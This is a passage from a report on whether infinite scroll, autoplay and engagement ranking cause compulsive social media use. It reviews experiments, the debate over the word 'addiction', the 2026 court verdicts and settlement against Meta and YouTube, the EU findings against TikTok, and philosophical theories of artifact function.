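Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling in the Deep*, studied 72 people for a week to see how their circumstances affected whether they responded to an interruption or resented it. Earlier interruptions worked at first, but people got used to them. *Can't Stop* (2026) tried to solve that problem with friction that increases the longer someone scrolls. It compared different kinds of this friction on short-video apps and examined how people's circumstances and traits affected how well they worked. People easily ignore weak friction and eventually remove strong friction because it annoys them. Gradual friction barely affects a two-minute visit and mainly affects long sessions, which are more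 likely to have gone on longer than the person wanted.

Another approach is to make people stop and decide when they open an app. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes a randomised trial of this approach with 269 Danish teenagers aged 13 to 17. It addresses visits that people never meant to make, whereas friction in the feed addresses visits that go on too long. Limits that people can extend only after a delay fall between these two approaches. They assume that temptation may fade within minutes, so people will choose more sensibly about five minutes from now than about this second.

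Which of these works best probably depends on why people stay on longer than they intended. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports interviews with people about sessions they regretted. Some said they hadn't noticed the time passing until afterwards, but others had been aware of it, including one who said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it."

The usual explanation of infinite scroll is that it removes the cue to stop. That fits people who lose track of time, and a page break might well help them. It fits less well for people who already had a cue, such as a deadline or a clock, and kept scrolling, so they may need something harder to override.

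None of these trials compares an endless feed with one that ends. Unlike the bottom of a page, an added interruption appears when the researchers choose and reminds participants that they are in a study. The Netflix researchers said the effect of infinite scroll still needed to be quantified. Critics of infinite scroll therefore have good evidence that interrupting people can help them, but much less evidence about how many minutes infinite scroll itself adds.

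### Ranking by engagement and ranking by request

People may also spend time on things they don't want because of what the feed shows them. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

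| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expresses, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 |
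| Happiness the reader feels | +0.12 |

The differences in what people said they wanted are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, people would rate a random tweet from the engagement ranking above one from the newest-first list about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, they would do so only about 45 times. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but people said they wanted the tweets it chose barely more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less.

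The overall result is still slightly positive, so the claim that engagement ranking feeds people things they don't want is too strong. Engagement ranking also left readers both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep the rankings that bring people back.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had asked for. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and insults aimed at the reader's own side. Insults aimed at the other side stayed about as common. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. There were also so few tweets to choose from that a civil tweet from an opponent may rarely have been available.

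Milli and colleagues measured whether people wanted the tweets in their feeds, but not whether they wanted to be on Twitter. Someone could welcome every item in a feed and still regret the time spent on it. The 2026 trial in which people preferred feeds built from interviews about what they wanted has the same limitation.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, came closer to linking content with time spent. They gave people a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. This group spent less time on the three sites, wrote posts that were less toxic, and moved some of their time to other social media, where the extension hid nothing. A later version, *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025), adds a survey experiment suggesting that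 toxic posts make people curious and that higher engagement doesn't always mean higher welfare.

Curiosity could plausibly lead someone to open an argument and regret it afterwards. The result also resembles Facebook's "bad for the world" test, in which hiding more of the bad posts led to fewer visits. But people may have moved to other sites because they missed the nastiness and went looking for it, or because they found their usual feeds emptier.

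In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 664 desktop users to study whether toxic posts affect mental health when people keep their access to the sites. Their design separates the effect of hiding toxic posts from the effect of quitting, but it can't fully isolate the effect of content, because hiding toxic posts also makes people spend less time on the sites.

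### The dispute over "addiction"

Allcott and colleagues put "addiction" in their title because their results met the economic definition. Doctors use other definitions. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's classification includes gaming disorder. As *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out, neither includes social media addiction, and researchers use "excessive", "pathological" and "problematic" for much the same thing.

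Bhargava and Velasquez (2020), in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, defend the word. They adopt the psychologist Mark Griffiths's view that every addiction has six components:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour
- it changes their mood
- they need more of it to get the same effect
- they feel distress without it
- it causes conflict with others or within themselves
- they relapse after trying to stop

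They argue that excessive internet use can show all six, that brain scans detect activity in the same areas as in other addictions, and that the same chemical pathways are involved. The last two arguments are less persuasive than the first, because food and music also engage the brain's reward system.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, by contrast, argue in a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* that most heavy use is habit, and that news coverage encourages people to call it addiction. According to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*, 18 percent of the 1,204 American Instagram users they studied agreed at least partly that they were addicted, but only about 2 percent had symptoms suggesting possible addiction. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American articles that used "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

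The researchers also think the "addiction" label does harm. According to Science Media Centre Spain's summary, *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), people who believe they are addicted find self-control harder and feel guiltier. Nature Asia (2025) adds that these people blame themselves and the platform more.

The word "habit" fits a person who opens Instagram at every bus stop without thinking, but not one who sets a limit on their use and gives up money to keep it, as many of Allcott and colleagues' participants did. In the economists' terms, habit is only half of the problem, and it is often harmless.

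The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi would reserve the word "addiction" for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her argument that applying the word to average users weakens the case against the companies by shifting attention from design to individual diagnosis.

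In *ADDICT*, a report for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues (2026) share Nesi's aim of getting people to look at what the companies built, but disagree about which vocabulary will do that. They think a diagnosis such as "internet use disorder" makes the problem look like the user's own, so they apply "addictive" to the design.

Much of the argument over how common the problem is comes from counting different things.

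| Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American Instagram users (Particle News) | Symptoms of possible addiction | about 2% |
| American Instagram users (Particle News) | Agreed at least partly that they were addicted | 18% |
| Adolescents in a WHO report on Europe (Wiesböck and colleagues) | Problematic social media use | 11% |
| Austrian students aged 15 to 16 (Wiesböck and colleagues) | Signs of problematic use | 10% |
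| Austrian students aged 15 to 16 (Wiesböck and colleagues) | Felt they spent too much time on social media | nearly 80% |
| American smartphone users (Allcott and colleagues) | Often had at least one sign of more severe addiction | 41% |

The two Austrian figures come from students of the same age, but one is eight times the other. The share whose use is compulsive probably lies between them, because many students who think they spend too long online have never seriously tried to cut back, and someone can fail to stop every night without showing signs of a disorder.

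### Present effects and past reasons

Nearly all these trials change one person's phone while everyone else's stays the same. A participant who gives up Instagram for three weeks still has friends who post there and expect replies, so staying away is harder than it would be if they had all left together. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) began as a paper on why small effects in experiments are compatible with large effects in the real world. Trials can also overstate effects, because volunteers may be unusually willing to change and a new tool may work best in its first week.

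Trials that measure unwanted time well tend to cover whole apps rather than single features, which are usually tested only for their effect on total time. Some of the 31 percent would remain even if Facebook went back to numbered pages and chronological order, because news of friends would still be more tempting than work. The 21 minutes on Netflix include episodes that people would have been sorry to miss. A better trial would let people choose every Sunday whether their feed should have an end for the coming week, and would record both their choices and how long they spent on the feed. A company could run this trial easily, but an outsider would struggle to.

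Even that trial wouldn't explain why a company kept the endless version. Suppose autoplay adds 21 minutes a day and viewers regret ten of them. Netflix may have kept autoplay because it increased total viewing, without separating the regretted minutes from the rest. It may have known about the ten and accepted them, or it may have been thinking mainly of convenience or cancelled subscriptions. The Netflix trial would have had the same result in every case. Finding no effect today wouldn't reveal the company's reasons either, since it may have kept a feature years ago for extra use that the feature no longer produces.

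Wiesböck and colleagues write that compulsive behaviour on these platforms is a strategic feature rather than an incidental one. They may be right, but experiments on users can't establish this, because the claim is about what companies knew and why they made their decisions. For Netflix's autoplay, the public evidence on that point is slight, consisting of the company's remark that the feature made it easier to watch more and an anonymous comment about the tests.

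## Courts and regulators judge addictive design, 2026

A lawsuit can produce evidence of why a company kept a feature, which experiments on users can't, because a court can force the company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. American courts did both in 2026. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's rules for large platforms, examined the same features that year.

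### Two verdicts in two days

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta, and the next day a jury in Los Angeles found against Meta and YouTube. The two juries had answered different questions, though newspapers treated the verdicts as a pair.

The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, settled with her before the trial. After five weeks, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 percent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million. These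 sums are small for both companies, but this was the first of three test cases, and thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and a Santa Fe jury had to decide whether the company had misled people. The jury also had to decide how many people under 18 used Meta's apps because nobody had properly told them of the risks, or would not have used them if somebody had. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites Meta data showing that the state averaged 180,116 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 between 2018 and 2024.

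Much of the New Mexico case concerned sexual exploitation, and the state legislature's briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), describes the case as being about protecting children from it. The $375 million is therefore a poor measure of what the jury thought of infinite scroll.

### Appeals, and a second judgment in New Mexico

Meta and Google asked the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. A judge considering such a request asks whether the evidence was enough to support the jury's decision, so she may uphold a verdict she would not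 have reached herself.

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July, with both companies to set out their arguments in later filings. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that one of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it isn't social media. That might matter for a claim about social comparison, but less for one about autoplay. Meta repeated that teen mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. It also said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict.

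Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the New Mexico case without a jury in May. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluted rivers and foul-smelling junkyards. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. The jury's penalty brought the total to $942 million.

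New Mexico had asked the court to ban autoplay, ban notifications during school and sleeping hours, and limit minors' use to 90 hours a month (KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026)). The judge's order runs for five years, limits teenagers' monthly use and restricts notifications, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

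### The August settlement

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and four of them went to trial first. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely. The two sides settled on 26 August, after Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

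The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not part of it, but Texas reached its own settlement for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states announced the deal as a proposal that needed a court's approval, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day, PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports. Meta has six months from the signing, until about the end of February 2027, to change its products.

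The table combines the terms for users under 18 from the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026).

| | From Meta's changes onward | If rival platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
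| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes | |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | |
| Like counts | Hidden | |
| Feed | Option of a feed that isn't personalised | |

According to California, only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. The two-hour daily limit Meta agreed to in Oakland allows about 60 hours a month. In the spring, New Mexico had requested a monthly limit of 90 hours, which is looser overall but would also let a teenager save up hours for the weekend.

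Meta will pay at most $17.2 billion over ten years. That averages $1.7 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the states will receive about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and together pay the same amount. Meta (2026) argued that the protections would be truly effective only if those two companies joined in.

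There is a good argument for that condition, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at 9 p.m. can open TikTok. Limits on one company may therefore move compulsive use elsewhere, as partly happened in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But the condition also serves Meta's interests, since it would protect the company from losing those teenagers to its competitors. It fits Aza Raskin's complaint that a company that lowers engagement on its own falls behind, and it suggests Meta would mind losing minutes less if its competitors lost them too.

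The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. Rubinowitz, a lawyer quoted by Techopedia, called the deal a major win for Meta because the states had gone to trial demanding an end to infinite scroll, autoplay and several other features. He also listed beauty filters, but that criticism is too sweeping because the settlement bans filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

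Of the settlement's terms, the pauses come closest to addressing infinite scroll, and Alabama says they are meant to interrupt endless scrolling. They restore a stopping point without making users click for the next page. The daily limit is cruder because it takes away the third hour both from a teenager who values it and from one who has been trying to stop since the first. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, breaks help a lot in a feed that people keep scrolling on impulse and are a nuisance in one that they don't, but the settlement applies the same breaks to both.

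An independent auditor will assess how well the measures work. If Meta introduces the pauses for some teenagers a few months before others, the auditor could measure how much scrolling had depended on the lack of a stopping point, which no outside researcher has managed to do. If every teenager gets the pauses, the limit and the night block on the same day, separating the effects will be about as hard as it was when Facebook launched the News Feed.

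### What Meta's documents add

A settlement decides no facts. The New Mexico judgment does, and it quotes from Meta's files at length.

"Teen Fundamentals", an Instagram presentation from May 2020 that drew on nearly 80 internal studies, is the most useful document on why features stayed. In one graphic, an arrow leads from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another leads from there to "Less Time Spent". Users had already told Facebook's researchers that notifications, more than anything else, made the app hard to put down. Anyone at Meta who had seen both results knew that cutting notifications would help people who struggled with this but would also reduce visits.

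The same presentation describes approval as a reward that keeps teenagers "coming back to the app", and lists likes, comments, follows and direct messages among its sources. It says teenagers are "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain responsible for judgement and planning matures last, and because novelty and reward drive their decisions. A company might record this to protect teenagers or to keep them using the app, and the passages in the judgment are consistent with either purpose, but they show that someone at Meta had considered this vulnerability.

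Several witnesses described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates (changes in numbers such as the tally of unread items) "addictive-like". Damon McCoy, an expert on safety systems at social media companies, testified that people inside Meta also regarded these features as "dark patterns", designers' term for interfaces that steer users against their own interests. Infinite scroll saves users clicks, which is a real benefit, so Meta could always say it kept the feature for that reason. It is harder to name a benefit of notifications that staff themselves considered to be of little value, unless the benefit was getting users to visit.

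An August 2022 presentation, "Late Night Use", reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. For 7.4 percent, that behaviour was using the app when most people would be asleep. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3.1 and 12.5 percent from Facebook's earlier surveys, because they cover teenagers on a different app and appear to be based on behaviour during the week rather than self-reports. The 18.3 percent presumably includes some teenagers who were happy with how they used the app.

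Soleio Cuervo, an early Facebook designer, said that there was no addiction metric in his day. By 2022 Meta had something close to one, at least for research. A company that can estimate problematic use from behaviour can log that estimate alongside time spent in every A/B test, and can check whether a new feature adds minutes at 4 p.m. or at 2 a.m. From then on, any team that launched features without checking the estimate did so by choice.

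According to a presentation from June 2023, younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives, and the ranking of teenagers' feeds was "especially driven by engagement terms". The second statement is more damaging because it describes how Meta chose to weight the ranking. Meta had reason to think that impulse misled teenagers more than adults, yet it gave predicted engagement an especially large role in determining what teenagers saw.

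Arvind Narayanan, whose account of recommender systems is used earlier in this report, testified that Meta could have asked users more often what they value, relied less on impulsive behaviour, and judged changes over a long period. In the material he examined, he found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. Such tests are poorly suited to detecting harms that build up over many launches.

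The judgment also cites a June 2019 test in which Meta found that 26 percent of the accounts it recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, explained that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, whatever those were. Software that ranks accounts by predicted response will make such recommendations unless someone prevents it. This harm came from optimising for engagement, but nobody at the company had reason to regard it as a benefit, which is much harder to say of teenagers' late-night scrolling.

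In Oakland, Béjar said that in his view Meta put profit before safety and cared how often and how long people used its products, because it earns nothing from someone who isn't using the app. He had run a team responsible for protecting users and later advised Instagram on well-being, so he had seen proposals succeed and fail. But he is also one of Meta's best-known critics, and every advertising business has the incentive he described.

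The executives' explanations were consistent. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that time spent was a proxy for value, and Cristos Goodrow said much the same of YouTube. Mosseri testified in New Mexico that Instagram's ranking had become better at understanding people's interests, and in Oakland he defended the company's progress on child safety, including teen accounts with more restrictive settings. These explanations may all be true, but they don't account for the testimony that Meta declined to make Instagram's break reminder the default because of its core metrics. Meta later accepted compulsory pauses, in August, when the alternative was to let a jury decide.

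The documents in the judgment show that Meta wanted engagement, knew which features produced it, and knew that some of those features made it hard for some people to stop. None of them records a meeting at which someone proposed removing infinite scroll and was refused because compulsive users would leave.

### The factory and its smoke

Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court may stop a factory's smoke but shouldn't demolish the building or make the owner pay for illnesses the smoke didn't cause. Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison and said that the platforms are the factory, the advertising and other content are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

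Comparing the harm to factory smoke implies that it is a side effect of producing something else, and the judge held Meta liable on that understanding. Elsewhere he wrote that Meta's platforms capture attention partly "by taking advantage of teenagers' developing brains", which suggests that exploiting teenagers' vulnerability is part of how the product works. He didn't need to choose between these accounts because nuisance law is the same for both.

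News reports blurred the difference between intending harm and knowingly causing it. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that the judge found Meta "intentionally" used features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The judgment does find that Meta designed its features to maximise engagement, but on harm it finds only that Meta acted "knowingly", which does not mean that Meta intended the harm.

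The judge also had to decide whether Meta's platforms had caused harm. His main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's school students along with published research. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Among children with any of the mental health problems he counted, the share was 21 percent. These figures imply that nearly half of the children surveyed (0.10 / 0.21 ≈ 48 percent) had at least one of those problems, so his definition was broad.

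Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but it can't have recorded them all. If unhappy children turn to social media for company, some of the difference he attributed to social media existed before they used it. His estimates also concern social media in general, not just Instagram and Facebook. In a 2024 survey cited in the judgment, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook.

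Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence. They also applied a stricter test than he had to. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it contributes in combination with other causes and is a significant link. He also relied on a California lead paint case, which held that a company can't escape liability just because its competitors added to the same nuisance.

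### The European Commission's preliminary findings

In Europe, the Commission was investigating the design of the products themselves, which it could do without an injured plaintiff. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the systemic risks that their design creates, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and take reasonable and effective measures to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Before any such decision, it issues preliminary findings that set out its case, so that the company can inspect the evidence and reply.

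The Commission issued the first of the year's findings on 6 February. They covered TikTok's design as a whole, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argued that these features constantly reward people with something new, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts users on a kind of autopilot that weakens self-control. It thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use in its own data, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that users could dismiss the app's screen-time tools too easily. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations. TikTok said the findings gave a false picture of its platform and that it would fight them.

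These demands went further than the American settlement six months later. The Commission was prepared to have infinite scroll removed, while the states accepted an endless feed that stops several times.

In July the Commission also issued preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram. In November it returned to TikTok with a separate complaint about the "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that it can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

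A small invented example shows how quickly such a loop could work. Suppose 5 percent of a teenager's feed consists of sad videos, and she spends twice as long on each of these as on anything else. Suppose also that each day's feed divides its videos in proportion to the time she gave each kind the day before. The odds of a sad video then double every day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
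| Share of sad videos | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |

She never searched for them, and may have lingered only because they worried her. A real feed adds variety on purpose and would move more slowly. The same loop also serves someone learning to repair bicycles, so whether it harms people depends on the content it leads them to.

That separates the November finding from the one in February. Only the February theory is about compulsive use. It concerns how long people stay, and would apply even to a feed of nothing but cooking videos. The November theory is about what people see while they are there, so it could apply to a teenager who stops after twenty minutes, as she intended.

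### What each law asks

Courts and regulators applied four tests in these cases, and a company's purpose decides none of them.

| Claim | Where | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Los Angeles | Did the company fail to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee, and was that failure a substantial factor in the harm? |
| Deception | New Mexico, first phase | Did the company mislead people about risks it knew of? |
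| Public nuisance | New Mexico, second phase | Did the company unreasonably interfere with a right that belongs to the public? |
| Digital Services Act | European Union | Did the company properly assess the risks of its design and reduce them? |

Suppose a video company tests a shorter autoplay countdown. Viewing rises by 2 percent, and the team launches it, thinking only of viewers who dislike waiting. A year later, the company's researchers find that most of the extra viewing by teenagers happens after midnight and that many of the teenagers regret it, but the company keeps the shorter countdown.

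A company that never wanted teenagers to lose sleep may still be negligent if it could have foreseen the harm and a reasonable company would have acted on it. It becomes liable for deception if it tells parents that its product has no effect on sleep. If enough children are affected for schools and hospitals to bear the cost, a judge may call it a nuisance. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires that the company act "knowingly", a condition it meets once it has read research showing the harm. The company could also breach the Digital Services Act before anyone loses sleep, by failing to assess the risk.

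A worse company can also escape liability under these tests. A company that tried to make people unable to stop, but failed, could not lose a negligence case because it would have harmed nobody. Even if it succeeded, a frank warning on the first screen would at least give it an answer to a deception claim.

Lawmakers and judges have good reasons to leave purpose out of the test for liability. A company is thousands of people with different aims, as the history of the Like button shows, and companies could easily evade a law that required proof of purpose by writing more careful emails. The harm to the injured person is also the same whether or not anyone intended it. Purpose matters most when courts decide punishment. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice. The second $3 million in Los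 Angeles, which was for punitive damages, therefore implies a harsher view of the companies' state of mind than the first, but not that they wanted people to be hooked.

The courts used the word "addiction" freely, although psychologists dispute whether it applies. Liability again required less than the headlines suggested, because a jury can find that a design injured someone without deciding how a diagnostic manual should classify the injury.

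### Whether design can be separated from content

The companies' main legal objection is that these cases are really about content. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American platforms from liability for what other people post on them, and the First Amendment protects their right to carry lawful speech. The plaintiffs therefore built their cases around infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Meta replied that K.G.M. had become attached to messages, likes and photos from other people, according to Hollingsworth LLP, a law firm that analysed the case.

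This argument has some merit, since an endless feed of blank pages would not hold anyone's attention. If duller posts would have led K.G.M. to put her phone down, the harm depended on posts that other people wrote.

But a harm can have two necessary causes, so the role of content doesn't excuse the design. Researchers can test the design's effect by changing it while keeping the content the same. The Netflix trial did this on a small scale. Both groups had the same catalogue, and the people without autoplay watched for a shorter time at a sitting. For features like autoplay, then, Kuhl's distinction between architecture and content is one that researchers can test by measurement.

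The distinction between design and content is weaker for a recommender system, because its function is to choose content. Changing the ranking changes which posts people see. A like count is also hard to classify, because it is both part of the interface and a total of what other people have expressed. Judge Biedscheid avoided part of the problem by declining to forbid any particular content. But he treated the exploitation that follows from a predator's message as a harm Meta produced, even though a third party wrote the message.

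If the appeal courts accept the companies' argument in full, the claims about autoplay and endless feeds will probably be the hardest to dismiss, and the claims about recommendations the easiest. The November finding against TikTok would be the hardest to defend in an American court because it depends on the subject of the videos. That is not an obstacle in Europe, where the Digital Services Act expressly covers recommender systems and lets the Commission consider the content they spread.

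### Whether the European theory is too mechanical

A different objection to the European approach is that it assumes a design feature affects everyone in the same way, when people's responses vary. In the February account, the feature switches the brain to autopilot, which leads to compulsive use. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems added only a few minutes a day for some users and well over an hour for others, on much the same apps. Some of the people interviewed about sessions they regretted had known how long they had been scrolling, which doesn't fit the autopilot account.

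A regulator can answer that a design may be risky even if it doesn't affect all users equally. Requiring seat belts is sensible even though most people who drive without one arrive safely. The test under the Act is whether a design makes harm more likely across millions of users, and a feature that has no effect on most of them can easily meet it if it strongly affects the rest.

That answer supports the finding of a risk better than it supports the remedy. Before ordering TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, the Commission should have some idea of how much that would reduce compulsive use, and no published trial has measured this. The evidence for the breaks it asked for is firmer. TikTok can run such a trial in a fortnight, and because the law makes platforms assess their own risks, it is fair to ask why TikTok hasn't published one.

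## Whether compulsive use is a selected function or a side effect

Judges and regulators could rule on infinite scroll and autoplay in 2026 without deciding what these features are for. Philosophers have several theories of what gives an artifact its function, and whether compulsive use could be a function depends on the theory. Some theories define function by what the artifact's makers or users intended, and others by why people kept making it.

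### Theories based on intentions and plans

The simplest theory is that an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. The function of infinite scroll would then be to save clicks, and compulsive use would be a side effect, because neither Hugh Williams nor Aza Raskin wanted it.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that makers are often a good guide to what a thing is for, but that their intentions don't determine its function. Thomas Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation and for preserving the last words of the dying, and for years he resisted selling it for music. Eaton thinks makers usually know a thing's function because they usually decide which version to make again. Raskin had no say in what Twitter or Facebook kept, so that reason doesn't apply to him.

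A more careful theory of this kind comes from Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*. They start from use plans. A use plan is a series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal, handling some object along the way, such as filling a coffee pot with water and a filter with grounds. On their theory, you are justified in giving an object a function if you meet these conditions:

- you believe the object can do the thing in question, and that the plan works partly because it can
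- you can justify both beliefs
- you have passed the plan on to other people, or learned it from someone who got it from the designer.

This separates a car's function of carrying people from its noise and pollution, since no plan for using a car relies on those.

The plan that reaches news feed users is something like "open the app, scroll until you have caught up, close it". Compulsive use is not part of that plan and defeats it. The company also has a plan, which is to sell advertising through the feed, and this works only if people stay. Houkes and Vermaas allow one object to serve several plans. Aspirin, for example, is a painkiller when taken occasionally in a large dose and a blood thinner when taken daily in a small one. A feed could likewise be for catching up in the user's plan and for holding attention in the company's.

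On this theory, compulsive use is itself a function only if someone at the company believed that the plan worked partly because people couldn't stop, and told colleagues so. Meta's "Teen Fundamentals" presentation comes close, because it describes both what brings teenagers back and why they are vulnerable, but the passages the New Mexico court quoted don't set out a plan that relies on that vulnerability. The theory also can't identify a function that nobody has noticed, because it is about when people are justified in calling something a function.

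### Theories based on history

Eaton's own theory is that artifacts get their functions much as dog breeds get their traits. The Basset Hound has very long ears because breeders wanted a dog that could track small game, and long ears help to trap scent. Few Bassets hunt now, at least in the United States, but breeders still choose long-eared dogs because people find them cute, so the ears have a new function. The ears also get little air and are prone to infection. Breeders don't select for the infections, which are a side effect of both the old function and the new one.

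Infinite scroll could have changed its function in the same way. Eaton adds that artifacts survive because some members of society, who needn't be the users, value what they do. A product manager can value a long session that the person scrolling would rather have cut short. So on this theory, compulsive use can be a function of infinite scroll if companies kept the feature because people used it compulsively.

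The share of scrolling that is compulsive doesn't settle whether compulsive use is a selected function or a side effect. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, yet that is what paper clips are for. A company could likewise have kept a feature because it caused compulsive use, even if such use was rare. Compulsive use could also be a common side effect of a feature the company kept for other reasons.

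The philosopher Beth Preston also bases an artifact's proper function on its history, but she thinks artifacts have "system functions" too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as whatever part a thing now plays in a larger system. Plates are for holding food, but a plate under a potted plant functions as a saucer. If an advertising business currently depends on minutes that people regret, producing those minutes is a system function of the feed, even if no company ever kept a feature for that reason. A thing can easily acquire functions of this kind, and they don't explain why the feature is there.

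Preston's view of intentions is more useful here. She argues that people get their purposes from their culture, along with its artifacts. Only someone who lives among plates and potted plants will think of putting a plate under a pot. Similarly, an engineer who joins a company with a watch-time target will soon want to raise watch time. New staff learn to want what existing features do through the same launch routine that keeps those features, so it may be impossible to say whether the intention or the function came first.

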